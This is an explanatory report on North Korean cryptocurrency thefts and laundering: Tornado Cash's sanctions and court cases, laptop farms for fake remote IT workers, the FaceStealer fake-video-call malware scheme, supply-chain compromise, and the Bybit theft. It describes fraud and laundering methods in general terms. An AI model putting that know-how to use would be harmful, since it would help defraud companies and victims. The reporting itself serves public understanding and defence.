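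Investigators can agree on the thief but disagree on the amount stolen. The FBI said the hackers took $60 million from the payment company Alphapo in 2023, while the UN's expert panel put the figure at $110 million, according to The Record. The FBI also gave lower figures than the panel for the thefts from Atomic Wallet and CoinsPaid, another payment company. One count may have included coins or addresses that were left out of the other. Annual totals can therefore be far off even when every theft is attributed correctly.

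### From hot wallets to bridges and back

Until about 2020, the hackers mostly stole coins that exchanges kept online. In the DragonEx theft, an employee tried out trading software from a fake company on a computer that held the private keys to the exchange's wallets, according to MIT Technology Review. CoinDesk reported that KuCoin's chief executive said thieves had the keys to its hot (online) wallets but had not touched its cold (offline) ones. An exchange could limit this kind of loss by keeping less money online. Coincheck had not done so, and whoever robbed it took more than 500 million NEM coins from a hot wallet, according to Fortune's *How to Steal $500 Million in Cryptocurrency* (2018).

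Bridges then became a better target, because a bridge has to keep a large reserve to back the tokens it issues, and on Ronin a few keys controlled all of it. Bridges are part of decentralised finance (DeFi), services that let people trade, lend or move cryptocurrency through programs on a ledger instead of through a company like an exchange. DeFi services lost more than 82% of the cryptocurrency stolen in 2022 by thieves of all kinds, and 64% of that came from bridges, according to Chainalysis figures reported by Forkast. Bridges therefore accounted for just over half of the year's total. OCCRP's *$3.8 Billion in Crypto Stolen Last Year, Mostly by North Korea* reported Chainalysis's estimate that North Korea stole $1.7 billion that year. About a third of this came from Ronin.

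The total amount of cryptocurrency stolen by all thieves fell by more than half in 2023, mainly because DeFi thefts declined, according to OCCRP's *Funds Stolen from 2023 Crypto Thefts Down More Than 50% from 2022* (2024). North Korea's known victims that year were payment companies, a betting site and the users of a wallet app. Help Net Security's *Cryptocurrency hackers stole $2.2 billion from platforms in 2024* reports that centralised services such as exchanges overtook DeFi as the main target in the middle of 2024.

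The hackers had changed their methods by the time they returned to exchanges. DMM Bitcoin lost 4,502.9 bitcoin after the hackers deceived an employee of Ginco, which managed a wallet for it, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack*. CPO Magazine's *US and Japanese Authorities Link $308 Million DMM Bitcoin Crypto Heist* reported that they then altered a transaction request. This let them reach money that a stolen hot-wallet key would not have released, as did the trick apparently played on WazirX's signers. DMM Bitcoin never recovered. Its owners closed it and transferred its assets to another Japanese financial group.

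The hackers probably go wherever a few people or keys control the most money. Exchanges fitted that description in 2018, bridges in 2022, and exchanges again once the hackers could get around multisignature wallets. They still attacked other targets, though. In April 2026 North Korean hackers took $285 million from the DeFi service Drift and $292 million from the KelpDAO bridge, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026*. Six months later they emptied the hot wallets of Binance, the target described in Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026).

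### Fewer and bigger thefts?

Chainalysis says North Korea now carries out fewer but larger thefts. In 2025 the number of attacks fell by 74% while the amount stolen rose by 51% to about $2 billion, DL News reported. The average loss per theft rose from $50.65 million in 2021 to $185.65 million in 2026, according to *전 세계 코인 해킹 피해 89%가 북한 연관…5년간 18조원 탈취 추정* (이, 2026).

The trend is less steady than those two averages suggest. In 2024 Chainalysis counted 47 North Korean thefts worth $1.34 billion, or about $29 million each, well below the 2021 average. The Binance theft inflates the 2026 average. TRM Labs puts that year's total at $7.4 billion, which at Chainalysis's average would mean about 40 thefts. Excluding Binance, they would average about $27 million. This estimate is rough because it combines two companies' counts, but it suggests that the typical theft has not grown much.

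For years, a few very large thefts have brought in most of the money North Korea steals. One theft, probably from KuCoin, made up 89% of the $316 million in the UN report that covered it. TRM Labs attributes 100 incidents since 2017 to North Korea, and five of them account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion total. The other 95 averaged about $39 million each, so the amount North Korea steals in a given year depends mostly on whether it succeeds in one or two very large thefts.

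## Tornado Cash and the legal fight over sanctioning a mixer

Most of the money from the Ronin theft went into Tornado Cash, a mixer on the Ethereum blockchain. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned the mixer. Two years later an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because nobody owns the mixer's core software.

### How the mixer works

Tornado Cash consists mainly of smart contracts, programs stored on a ledger that run automatically when someone sends them a transaction. Each of its main pools takes deposits of only one size, either 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether. If people could deposit any amount, an observer could match a deposit of 7.43 ether to a withdrawal of the same amount.

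Suppose Ana and nine strangers each put 10 ether into the same pool. Ana's computer generates a long random number, her secret note, and calculates a scrambled version that nobody can unscramble. The ledger stores the scrambled version with her deposit. A week later, she decides to withdraw her 10 ether to a new address. Her computer produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation which shows that she knows the note behind one of the ten deposits without showing which one. It also sends a serial number derived from the note, so she can't use the same note twice. The pool checks the proof and pays the new address.

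Anyone reading the ledger sees ten deposits and one payment to an unfamiliar address. Without other clues, each depositor is equally likely to be the recipient, so an observer who guesses Ana has a 1 in 10 chance of being right.

Timing can reduce this privacy. If only Ana and one stranger had made deposits before the withdrawal, the chance that it was Ana's would be 1 in 2, because the other eight depositors would have had nothing to withdraw yet. Amounts can remove the privacy completely. If Ana makes four of the ten deposits, six strangers make one each, and four withdrawals then go to a single address, they can be traced to Ana because only she deposited that much.

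A thief with a very large sum also risks filling most of the pool with his own money. If he makes eight of the ten deposits, any withdrawal is 80% likely to be stolen money, even if an investigator can't tell which deposit it came from. The Ronin hackers made 1,751 deposits worth $449.1 million, according to *How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of 27 laundering cases. That is about $256,000 per deposit, so most must have gone into the 100-ether pool.

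Withdrawals also cost a fee in ether, which a new address does not have. Independent operators called relayers pay the fee and keep part of the withdrawal. They later became important in court because they were one of the few parts of the system that earned anyone money.

### The sanctions of August 2022

The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, three months after sanctioning another mixer, Blender.io. This was the Treasury's first listing of a software protocol rather than an organisation, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022). Americans could no longer use the mixer, and those with money in its pools had to apply for a licence to withdraw it.

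North Korean laundering was a large part of the reason for the sanctions on Tornado Cash. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) put the total laundered through the mixer since 2019 at more than $7 billion. This included over $455 million that Lazarus Group had stolen from Ronin and more than $96 million from the theft from Harmony's bridge. The Treasury said Tornado Cash had "repeatedly failed to impose effective controls" against laundering. Unlike an exchange, which can refuse a withdrawal, the mixer's pools pay anyone who has a valid note.

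The Treasury's $7 billion total is hard to accept as a measure of crime because it probably includes nearly everything that had passed through Tornado Cash, lawful or not. Nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 had links to laundering, according to Judge Willett's opinion for the appeals court in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). The Treasury's North Korean figures are much more reliable, since Fu and colleagues traced almost the same amounts on the ledger.

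American sanctions law lets the president block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. The Treasury therefore had to show that Tornado Cash counted as a person and that it had property. In November 2022 it replaced the first listing with a second, which also relied on an order against supporters of North Korea. According to *A Whirlwind of Change* (Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues, 2025), the Treasury now described Tornado Cash as an organisation made up of its founders, other developers and a DAO. The DAO was a body in which holders of the TORN token could vote on some features. The Treasury did not claim that North Korea owned or ran any part of Tornado Cash.

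### The users' lawsuit

Six users sued, and the exchange Coinbase paid for the case, according to Kitco's *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash* (2025). They had ordinary reasons for wanting privacy. Tyler Almeida had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared Russian hackers would target him if they traced the gift. Kevin Vitale began using it after someone connected his cryptocurrency dealings to his home address. Anyone who links a person to a cryptocurrency address can see that address's whole payment history.

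The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas sided with the Treasury in its August 2023 *Order*. The judge compared the smart contracts to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to serve whoever puts money in. He also found that the DAO had an interest in the contracts because it profited from the mixing.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that decision on 26 November 2024. Its reasoning depended on a 2020 ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, in which the developers gave up their ability to change the pools' code. This made at least twenty smart contracts immutable, meaning that nobody can alter, remove or switch them off.

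Willett reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that owning a thing normally includes being able to keep others from using it. Because nobody can keep anyone out of the pools, he concluded that they are not property and that the Treasury cannot block them.

The Treasury pointed out that its regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". Willett answered that a contract needs two parties and that someone using an immutable program has no counterparty. Unlike the owner of a vending machine, who can unplug it, the developers could not shut down the pools, even to keep North Korea out. He considered the pools tools for providing a service rather than a service themselves, because a service involves human effort. Some TORN holders did profit from fees, but these came from a separate register of relayers, which could still be changed,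 and not from the pools.

Willett also noted that the sanctions had not stopped the North Koreans from withdrawing their money, because the pools kept running. But sanctions could still make stolen money easier to spot, because a pool hides a thief only among its other users. Suppose a thief makes four of ten deposits and six lawful users make one each. If five of those six obey the ban and stay away, the thief's share rises from 40% to 80%. Sanctions would achieve this by taking privacy away from people who had done nothing wrong.

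That effect had no bearing on the legal question of what Congress had authorised in 1977. Willett accepted that the result had real disadvantages and said Congress would have to fix them.

The ruling covers less than its supporters hoped. The law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that the reasoning would not protect the many decentralised services that keep some control over their software. The court also did not decide whether Tornado Cash could count as an organisation. But Levy's article *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, named after the case, argues that the government can no longer use the same laws to ban Bitcoin.

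### The delisting

According to the DeFi Education Fund, an industry advocacy group, the Treasury asked the trial court to confine the judgment to the immutable contracts and argued that cancelling the whole listing would harm national security. The Treasury then removed Tornado Cash from the list itself on 21 March 2025 and informed the court in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025).

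Three days earlier the Treasury had argued that a delisting would leave the court with nothing to decide. The users objected that the Treasury could list the mixer again. Greenbacker and colleagues thought the Treasury wanted to avoid a broader ruling that would restrict its powers in later cases. The judge ruled for the users in April 2025 and barred the Treasury from enforcing the old listing. Two other mixers, Blender.io and Sinbad.io, stayed on the sanctions list after the delisting, as did one of Tornado Cash's founders.

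### The prosecutions of the developers

Prosecutors could charge Tornado Cash's three known developers whether or not anyone owned the software. Dutch police arrested one of them, Alexey Pertsev, in August 2022, within days of the sanctions. A Dutch court convicted him of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed, and the court released him under electronic monitoring in February 2025 so that he could prepare his appeal.

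The United States charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov in August 2023. Two years later a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

The main question is how much control over a program makes its developer responsible for what strangers do with it. Storm could not stop the pools or take anyone's coins, which makes him seem like someone who only wrote a tool. But Tornado Cash also had a website and a relayer system that people could still change. The developers could have added checks to both, though a determined thief could have avoided them by using the pools directly.

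Prosecutions are easier when a mixer has an operator. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixer Bitcoin Fog. The parties disputed whether the forensic evidence reliably tied him to the service, whereas Storm's role in building Tornado Cash is not in doubt.

### Use of the mixer before, during and after the sanctions

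Before the sanctions, the share of North Korea's stolen cryptocurrency that passed through mixers rose from 21% in 2019 to 42% in 2020 and more than 65% in 2021, according to figures Willett quotes.

People kept using Tornado Cash while it was under sanctions. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counted 36,435 deposits, or about 40 a day, and 35,076 withdrawals between November 2022 and early May 2025. The mixer was under sanctions for all but the last seven weeks of that period. The count starts three months after the listing, so it cannot show how many users the sanctions drove away.

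Some of those who kept using Tornado Cash were criminals. Dau and colleagues studied scammers who create an address resembling one the victim already pays, then send the victim a tiny transfer so that the victim later copies the wrong address. About $38 million of the proceeds went into Tornado Cash, compared with $18 million into all the other public services the study tracked combined.

Thieves who stole large sums also kept using Tornado Cash after the sanctions. They used it in nine of the ten thefts from 2023 and 2024 in Fu and colleagues' dataset, depositing about $360 million. The largest deposits came from the thefts from the exchange HTX and its related HECO bridge ($181.6 million) and from WazirX ($152.2 million). The figures are grouped by the year of the theft, so a little of this money may have entered the mixer after the delisting. Even so, the ban on Americans using the mixer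 did not stop North Korea, which the US and South Korea blame for the WazirX theft.

### Twenty-seven laundering cases

Fu and colleagues collected public investigations of attacks between 2020 and 2025 in which the thieves used Tornado Cash or Railgun, a rival mixer. They kept only cases where they could verify at least one deposit and one withdrawal on the ledger, then traced the money back from each deposit and forward from each withdrawal. The resulting dataset contained 9,300 mixer transactions and about $1.1 billion in deposits, which they compared with other people's use of the mixers on the same days.

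Ronin, WazirX and Harmony make up about 65% of the $1.1 billion, so thefts blamed on North Korea account for most of the money but not most of the cases. Other users deposited about $1.2 billion on the same days, so stolen money was nearly half of all deposits on those days. The real share may be higher, because the other users' deposits could include unidentified laundering.

The thieves moved money differently from ordinary users. Their money took a median of 10.5 days to reach the mixer, compared with 2.8 hours for other users' money. After a withdrawal, it took a median of 6.7 days to reach an exchange or other known service, compared with two hours. But they usually made a withdrawal within a day of a deposit, though not necessarily of the same coins. They also clustered their deposits, with an average of a third of a case's deposits falling within a single hour.

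Controls at the mixers caught little of this. Tornado Cash has a tool that lets users prove where their money came from, but it is voluntary, and the pools check nothing. In the Harmony case, relayers kept an average of about 81 ether from each of eight 100-ether withdrawals. Nothing in the system reacted to these strange fees, and Fu and colleagues suspect that the relayers were working with the launderers.

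Railgun does compare deposits with lists of suspect addresses. Of the 37 addresses from which launderers deposited funds, 28 never had a deposit flagged. The lists often lagged behind the thefts, and Railgun did not recheck earlier deposits or screen withdrawals. This evidence comes from only three cases, but it suggests that similar screening would not have made much difference to Tornado Cash.

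Investigators can't rely on simple matching either. Fu and colleagues tested three common methods of linking deposits to withdrawals, and the best found anything in only 4 of the 27 cases. The methods would probably do worse on other cases, since the study includes only those in which someone had already identified withdrawals. The tracing also contains errors. The WazirX case supposedly spans 1,081 days, longer than the time between the theft in July 2024 and the study's publication in December 2026, so it must include some transactions from before the theft.

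The differences in behaviour were more useful. Fu and colleagues used them to train a program, MixGuard, to recognise laundering without working out which deposit funded which withdrawal. On cases it had not seen in training, 95.76% of the transactions it flagged were laundering. About 1 in 24 flags was a false alarm, which would matter to a lawful user if an exchange froze accounts because of them.

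They also ran MixGuard on Ethereum data from January 2026, ten months after the delisting, and confirmed four laundering incidents worth more than $15 million. They reported the incidents to Tornado Cash and to Etherscan, a website for viewing the Ethereum ledger. Etherscan can label the addresses as suspicious, but nobody at Tornado Cash can block them from using the pools.

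## Fake employees, fake recruiters and fake video calls

North Koreans usually get into foreign companies by pretending to be someone else. IT workers apply for remote jobs under borrowed names, do the work and hand over most of the salary. Hackers pose as employers, investors or old friends to trick someone with access to cryptocurrency into installing malware. This brings in less predictable sums than the jobs, which provide a fairly steady income, but it led to several of the largest thefts, including those from Ronin and Binance.

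### A laptop farm in Arizona

An American company that hires a remote programmer often mails a laptop to the new employee's home and expects it to connect from there. A North Korean in China who takes such a job therefore needs an American address and someone living there to keep the laptop online and let him control it remotely. The company then sees its laptop connecting from an ordinary home. Investigators call a home that hosts such laptops a laptop farm.

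Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from her house in Litchfield Park, Arizona. Her case is among the largest such cases American prosecutors have brought, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). She helped North Koreans use 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 American companies, including a carmaker, an aerospace manufacturer and a major television network. Agents who searched the house in October 2023 seized more than 90 laptops. Chapman had kept notes matching each laptop to a company and a false employee. She had also shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

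Chapman also handled the wages. Companies paid them into her bank accounts or sent cheques, which she forged. She then passed the money on to people overseas. Much of the income appeared in American tax records as the earnings of the real people whose names the workers used.

The scheme brought in more than $17 million. Chapman pleaded guilty in February 2025, and in July a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. She also had to forfeit $284,555.92 that was on its way to the North Koreans and pay another $176,850.

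The workers used each stolen identity to get jobs with four or five employers on average, and each employer paid about $55,000. That is well under a year's salary for an American programmer, so most of the jobs must have been short or part-time, and the workers made their money by getting hired repeatedly.

### What the helpers earned

In November 2025 the Justice Department announced that five more helpers had pleaded guilty. Their schemes affected more than 136 American companies and earned North Korea over $2.2 million.

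Three of the five, Audricus Phagnasay, Jason Salazar and Alexander Travis, pleaded guilty in the state of Georgia. They had lent their names to workers abroad and hosted the laptops. Salazar and Travis, a serving soldier, also took drug tests for the workers. Erick Prince used his company, Taggcar, to supply supposedly certified IT workers to American firms. The fifth, a Ukrainian, Oleksandr Didenko, sold stolen American identities that workers used at 40 companies. The $2.2 million seems to exclude what Didenko's customers earned, since the salaries in the Georgia and Taggcar cases alone add up to $2.22 million.

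In June 2025 the Justice Department charged two other helpers, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang of New Jersey, over North Korean workers' jobs at more than 100 companies. The two men had allegedly set up shell companies with websites so that the workers would appear to come from real American businesses. *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* (Gerut, 2026) describes a smaller laptop farm that Matthew Knoot ran in Nashville.

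| Helpers | Employers | Salaries paid | Average per employer | Helpers' pay | Helpers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 309 | Over $17 million | $55,000 | Not stated | – |
| The Wangs and four others | Over 100 | Over $5 million | $50,000 | At least $696,000 | 14% |
| Phagnasay, Salazar and Travis | Not stated | $1.28 million | – | At least $59,347 | 5% |
| Prince | 64 | $943,069 | $15,000 | $89,000 | 9% |
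| Knoot | 4 | Over $250,000 | $63,000 | $15,100 | 6% |

The helpers got a small part of the money and took most of the risk. Knoot and Prince were each sentenced to 18 months in prison in May 2026. According to Gerut, that brought the number of Americans imprisoned for this kind of work since the start of 2025 to at least nine. Knoot also had to give up the whole $15,100 and pay the companies the same amount. The North Koreans who hired them were abroad and lost little except the jobs.

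Besides the salaries, the companies in the Wang case spent at least $3 million on lawyers, network repairs and other costs. One worker also allegedly copied technical data from a Californian defence contractor, including files under American arms export controls.

### Employees who steal

A programmer at a cryptocurrency company may be able to steal much more than the job pays. The Justice Department's *Four North Koreans Charged in Nearly $1 Million Cryptocurrency Theft Scheme* describes a team that travelled to the United Arab Emirates in October 2019 and applied for jobs from there. A blockchain company in Atlanta hired Kim Kwang Jin in about December 2020. A Serbian company hired Jong Pong Ju, who called himself Bryan Cho, in May 2021. Jong then recommended "Peter Xiao", who was actually his teammate Chang Nam Il, and the company hired him too.

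According to an indictment from June 2025, both employers eventually gave the men projects that involved the company's coins. In February 2022 Jong took about $175,000. A month later Kim changed the code of two of his employer's smart contracts and took about $740,000. The two men sent the coins through Tornado Cash to exchange accounts that Chang and the fourth man, Kang Tae Bok, had opened with false Malaysian documents. All four were still at large when prosecutors published the indictment, so no court had tested these allegations.

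Kim had worked for the company for about 15 months, and at the common quota of $10,000 a month he would have needed more than six years to earn $740,000. IT workers still steal coins fairly rarely for the number of jobs they hold, probably because most employers have no coins that a programmer can reach. A theft also ends the job and draws attention to everyone the thief recommended.

Stolen data is easier to get. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) explains that most workers have to record their screens so that their managers can check on them. Most workers therefore send company information outside the company, even if they only mean to do the job. After losing the job, some demand payment to keep the information private. The FBI has also seen workers threaten violence to get money.

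### Getting the wages home

A North Korean working under a false American name can't ask his employer to send his salary to Pyongyang. Often he gives the employer someone else's bank account, and the account's owner forwards the money abroad and keeps a cut, according to IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint warning from several governments. (IC3 is the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime.) Other workers ask for cryptocurrency or use a money-transfer service.

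North Korea still has to convert wages paid in cryptocurrency into money it can spend. In October 2026, the US Treasury blacklisted two Russians, Vitold Obertas and Ilya Boykov, and accused each of handling about $3.5 million for Amnokgang, a North Korean shell company (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). North Korean bankers abroad, such as Sim Hyon Sop, have also collected and converted wages.

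The same sanctions covered six workers who had earned at least $750,000 since 2025, an average of $125,000 each. Spread over as much as 22 months, that could be less than $6,000 a month each, which is below the usual quota. They may have earned more, because the Treasury may not have found all their earnings.

### How much the jobs bring in

Estimates of the yearly total differ by a factor of three. Gerut cites a UN estimate of $250 million to $600 million a year. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimated $350 million to $800 million for 2024. In March 2026 the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* put the 2024 income at nearly $800 million, the top of the Team's range.

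The two largest prosecuted cases allow a rough check, since each employer in them paid about $50,000. At that rate, $350 million a year would take 7,000 employers and $800 million would take 16,000. The Monitoring Team counts about 3,200 IT workers at most, so each would need about two employers a year to reach the lower figure and five to reach the higher one.

Two is plausible because many workers hold several jobs at once. Five is possible only if nearly all of them do very well. The check has weaknesses, since police raids may have cut short the jobs in these cases and the Team thinks its own headcount is too low. American agencies also say the best workers earn up to $300,000 a year. Even so, the lower half of the range seems more likely than the Treasury's figure.

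Only a small part of this money has appeared in court cases. The salaries in the table and about $3 million in a case from October 2026 total roughly $27 million over several years, about a tenth of the lowest estimate for a single year.

### What changed in 2026

The scheme kept growing despite the prosecutions. The security company CrowdStrike identified 33 IT-worker operations inside companies in March 2025 and 45 in March 2026, according to Gerut. Better detection may explain part of the increase. TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes to target marketing, sales, and medical* reported in September that another security company, Huntress, had found workers also seeking jobs outside technology, in healthcare, sales and marketing.

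In October the Justice Department (2026) announced its largest group of searches so far. Agents had searched more than 40 homes in Texas in late September and taken 187 laptops and other devices. Prosecutors also charged 14 people, ten of them in China, over jobs at more than 70 companies between 2019 and 2025 (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*). The searches and charges may be unrelated. The department did not answer when asked whether they were connected (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*).

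The FBI says workers now use more laptop farms with fewer machines in each, so that they lose fewer in any one raid. The searches fit this. Chapman had more than 90 laptops in one house. In June 2025 agents took about 137 from 21 places, an average of between six and seven each, and in the Texas searches they found fewer than five devices per home. Some of the homes may have held none, because agents also searched places they only suspected.

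Helpers now do more than host laptops. Workers pay Americans to sit through interviews, appear in meetings, give fingerprints and lend out old social media accounts. The workers look for people short of money, and the first request can seem harmless. They also pass whole jobs to freelancers in Pakistan, India, Nigeria and nearby countries for a fraction of the salary.

Suppose a job pays $8,000 a month. If a freelancer does the work for $1,500 and an American helper takes $800, the North Korean keeps $5,700 for managing the arrangement. He could run five such jobs at once and bring in $28,500 a month, nearly three times the usual quota. His own working hours would no longer limit his income, but he would depend on more people who could report him or make mistakes.

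CrowdStrike helped with the Texas operation but expected it to have little lasting effect, mostly limited to the area of the raids. That seems right, because seizing a laptop ends one job, and the worker can apply for another the same day.

### Why companies struggle to screen them out

Companies cannot rely on a single warning sign, because honest remote workers also change addresses, use remote-access software and have poor webcams. If 10 of a company's 1,000 applicants are North Korean, and a sign appears in 80% of them and 10% of the others, then 8 North Koreans and 99 honest applicants will show it. Rejecting everyone who shows the sign would be unfair, and the company would lose many good applicants.

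Now suppose the company checks for three such signs, which occur independently. About five North Koreans and one honest applicant will show all three. The company can look closely at six people, but it will have missed half of the impostors. Real signs often occur together, so the improvement would be smaller. The FBI recommends this general approach, with checks that continue after hiring, and warns that aggressive screening carries an unusually high risk of false alarms.

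### Hackers who pose as employers

North Koreans also target people looking for work. In September 2026 the United States and its allies warned about hackers who posed as employers, including AI companies, and got into the networks of tens of thousands of job seekers, according to Otto. The hackers work for the Munitions Industry Department, which also supplies fake applicants.

A job seeker makes a good target because he expects to talk to strangers, open their files and prove his skills. In the last quarter of 2025, a group that CrowdStrike calls Stardust Chollima approached people at at least 21 cryptocurrency and financial technology firms within two months. Gerut reported that its members posed as recruiters on LinkedIn and Telegram and sent ordinary-looking programming tests that contained malware. If the applicant opens the test on a work computer, the hackers may reach his current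 employer's systems as well as his own cryptocurrency.

### FaceStealer

In November 2026 the US government described a scheme in which hackers impersonate people the victim already knows. The FBI calls it FaceStealer and blames the group known as CryptoCore or Bluenoroff, which is separate from TraderTraitor. The hackers took more than $400 million in 18 months, according to the FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026).

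Suppose the hackers have broken into the computer of Carla, an investor. They control her Telegram account and have a video of her that they secretly recorded while she waited for a call to begin. They read her old chats with Ben, who runs a small cryptocurrency company, and write to him from her account to suggest a call. Ben accepts and gets an ordinary calendar invitation. Shortly before the call, the hackers use Carla's account to send him a link to a copy of Zoom or Microsoft Teams on their own server. The page starts recording Ben as soon as he opens it.

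Ben waits in what looks like a normal lobby. When the call starts, he sees old recordings of Carla, and perhaps a few other people, moving about and looking at their screens. A message from Carla then tells him that nobody can hear him and that he needs to install an update. He installs it because several people seem to be waiting for him. The "update" is malware that records what he types, steals the logins saved in his browser and lets the hackers return later. They can now take his coins, lock him out of Telegram and use his face to deceive his contacts.

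The fake audio problem gives Ben a reason to install something. It also hides the main weakness of a recording, which is that it can't answer questions. Once everyone believes the sound is broken, it seems natural for Carla to type instead of talk.

In several cases the hackers waited months, or even more than a year, for the balance in a wallet to grow before stealing from it. Victims may therefore have had no reason to connect the loss with an awkward video call long before.

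Investigators seized more than 900 recordings of victims. If every victim had lost money, the average loss would be about $440,000, but some may have had no coins to steal. The losses total about $270 million a year, close to the lowest estimate of what IT workers earn.

The FBI says the number of targets "grows exponentially" because each victim's contacts become the next targets. That is true of potential targets, but the number of new victims grows from round to round only if each victim leads to more than one other on average. With an average of 1.2, an initial group of 100 would lead to about 620 new victims in the tenth round. With an average of 0.8, the tenth round would produce only about 11, and the hackers would have to keep finding new people by other means. Nobody has published the real average.

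Ben could have protected himself by calling Carla on her phone. The hackers controlled her messaging account and had recordings of her face, but they probably could not have answered her phone in her voice. The Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized the cloud servers behind the scheme. The seizure will interrupt the scheme, but the hackers could rent new servers and may still have copies of the recordings.

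### How much of this is AI?

North Koreans use AI in both deceptions. IT workers use it to make profile pictures, write large numbers of CVs and cover letters, and alter their faces and voices in interviews, according to *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. First Financial and Technical Development Center, one of the companies the Treasury blacklisted in October 2026, had helped workers use AI to get hired. The governments' July alert lists clumsily translated English as a warning sign but adds that language models can now produce convincing messages.

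CrowdStrike found that Stardust Chollima used AI to create fake interviewers and meeting rooms from pictures of real executives and offices. The FaceStealer hackers have made deepfakes (videos in which AI imitates a real person) of well-known figures in the cryptocurrency industry. The deepfakes only need to match the quality of a webcam, and they let the hackers impersonate someone whose computer they have never broken into.

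According to the FBI's technical alert, the hackers behind FaceStealer still rely overwhelmingly on real recordings. A stolen video of a friend comes with the friend's real account and chat history, which a deepfake of a famous stranger lacks. Some accounts overstate AI's role in the campaign. The Justice Department called it "Super Intelligence-Enabled", using "super intelligence" to mean AI, and The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026) put deepfake calls in its headline.

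North Korea's IT workers have had access to face-altering software for years, yet in 2026 they were paying more Americans to appear in interviews for them. A real person can answer an unexpected question, show an identity card and go to a clinic for a drug test. AI probably helps the workers most with writing, because it lets each of them apply for many more jobs, and in better English. No published estimate shows how much more money North Korea's workers and hackers have made because of AI.

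### Why people are easier to attack than cryptography

A private key for Bitcoin or Ethereum is one of about 10<sup>77</sup> possible numbers. The best published method for finding a key on ordinary computers avoids trying them all, but a billion machines each taking a billion steps a second would still need about ten trillion years to find one. None of the large thefts described so far involved breaking the cryptography this way.

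But an exchange has to use its keys, so some employee or computer must be able to approve a payment. A hacker who controls that employee's machine, or changes what appears on its screen, can get a valid signature without knowing anything about the mathematics behind it. Some thieves instead exploit errors in a program's code, which doesn't require breaking a key either.

Hackers can also try many people and need only one to make a mistake. If each employee independently has a 1% chance of falling for a well-made approach, the chance that at least one does is 63% among 100 employees and 95% among 300. The true rate may be higher than 1%. When hackers wrote to sixteen addresses at Bangladesh Bank in 2015, at least three computers tried to download the false CV.

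Training can lower these odds, but a large company should still assume that someone will be fooled. It can limit the losses by approving payments only on computers that staff never use for email or calls, and by delaying large withdrawals until a second person has checked them through a separate channel. The thefts from Ronin and DMM Bitcoin each began with one deceived employee, and they became so large because there were too few safeguards between that employee's access and the money.

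### Tampered developer software

Hackers can also reach a company through the software it uses. Programmers usually build on open-source libraries, which are free collections of code that anyone can inspect and reuse. A popular library may have only one or two maintainers. If hackers take over a maintainer's account, they can add malware to the next update, and thousands of companies may install it automatically without any of their employees making a mistake.

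In 2026 the FaceStealer hackers contacted the maintainer of a widely used library for JavaScript, the main programming language of websites, and after several exchanges persuaded the maintainer to join a fake Teams call. The maintainer recognised at least one of the people on the screen. The FBI says the hackers came close to using this one victim to reach potentially millions of others.

Hackers can rob a company by compromising a smaller supplier that it depends on. In February 2025, hackers robbed the exchange Bybit through the laptop of a software developer at another company, whose platform Bybit used to manage its coins.

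## The 2025 Bybit theft and how the money was laundered

On 21 February 2025, hackers took about 401,000 ether and a smaller amount of related tokens from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai. The coins were worth about $1.46 billion, more than twice the loss from Ronin, making this the largest cryptocurrency theft recorded until then. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor. The hackers took control of the wallet without having Bybit's private keys. They altered a web page that Bybit's staff used to approve payments, and the staff unknowingly signed the wallet over to them.

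### How the hackers reached the approval page

Bybit kept the ether in a cold wallet that paid out only when three people approved. They prepared and signed payments through the website of Safe, a company that provides multisignature wallets.

Safe and Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated the theft and found that the hackers had broken into a Safe developer's laptop on 4 February, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). The developer had downloaded what looked like a program for simulating stock investments, probably because someone had asked for help with it. TraderTraitor had used that trick on other developers. The hackers stole temporary login tokens from the laptop, which let them into Safe's cloud storage without a second security check. They worked during the developer's usual hours to avoid attention.

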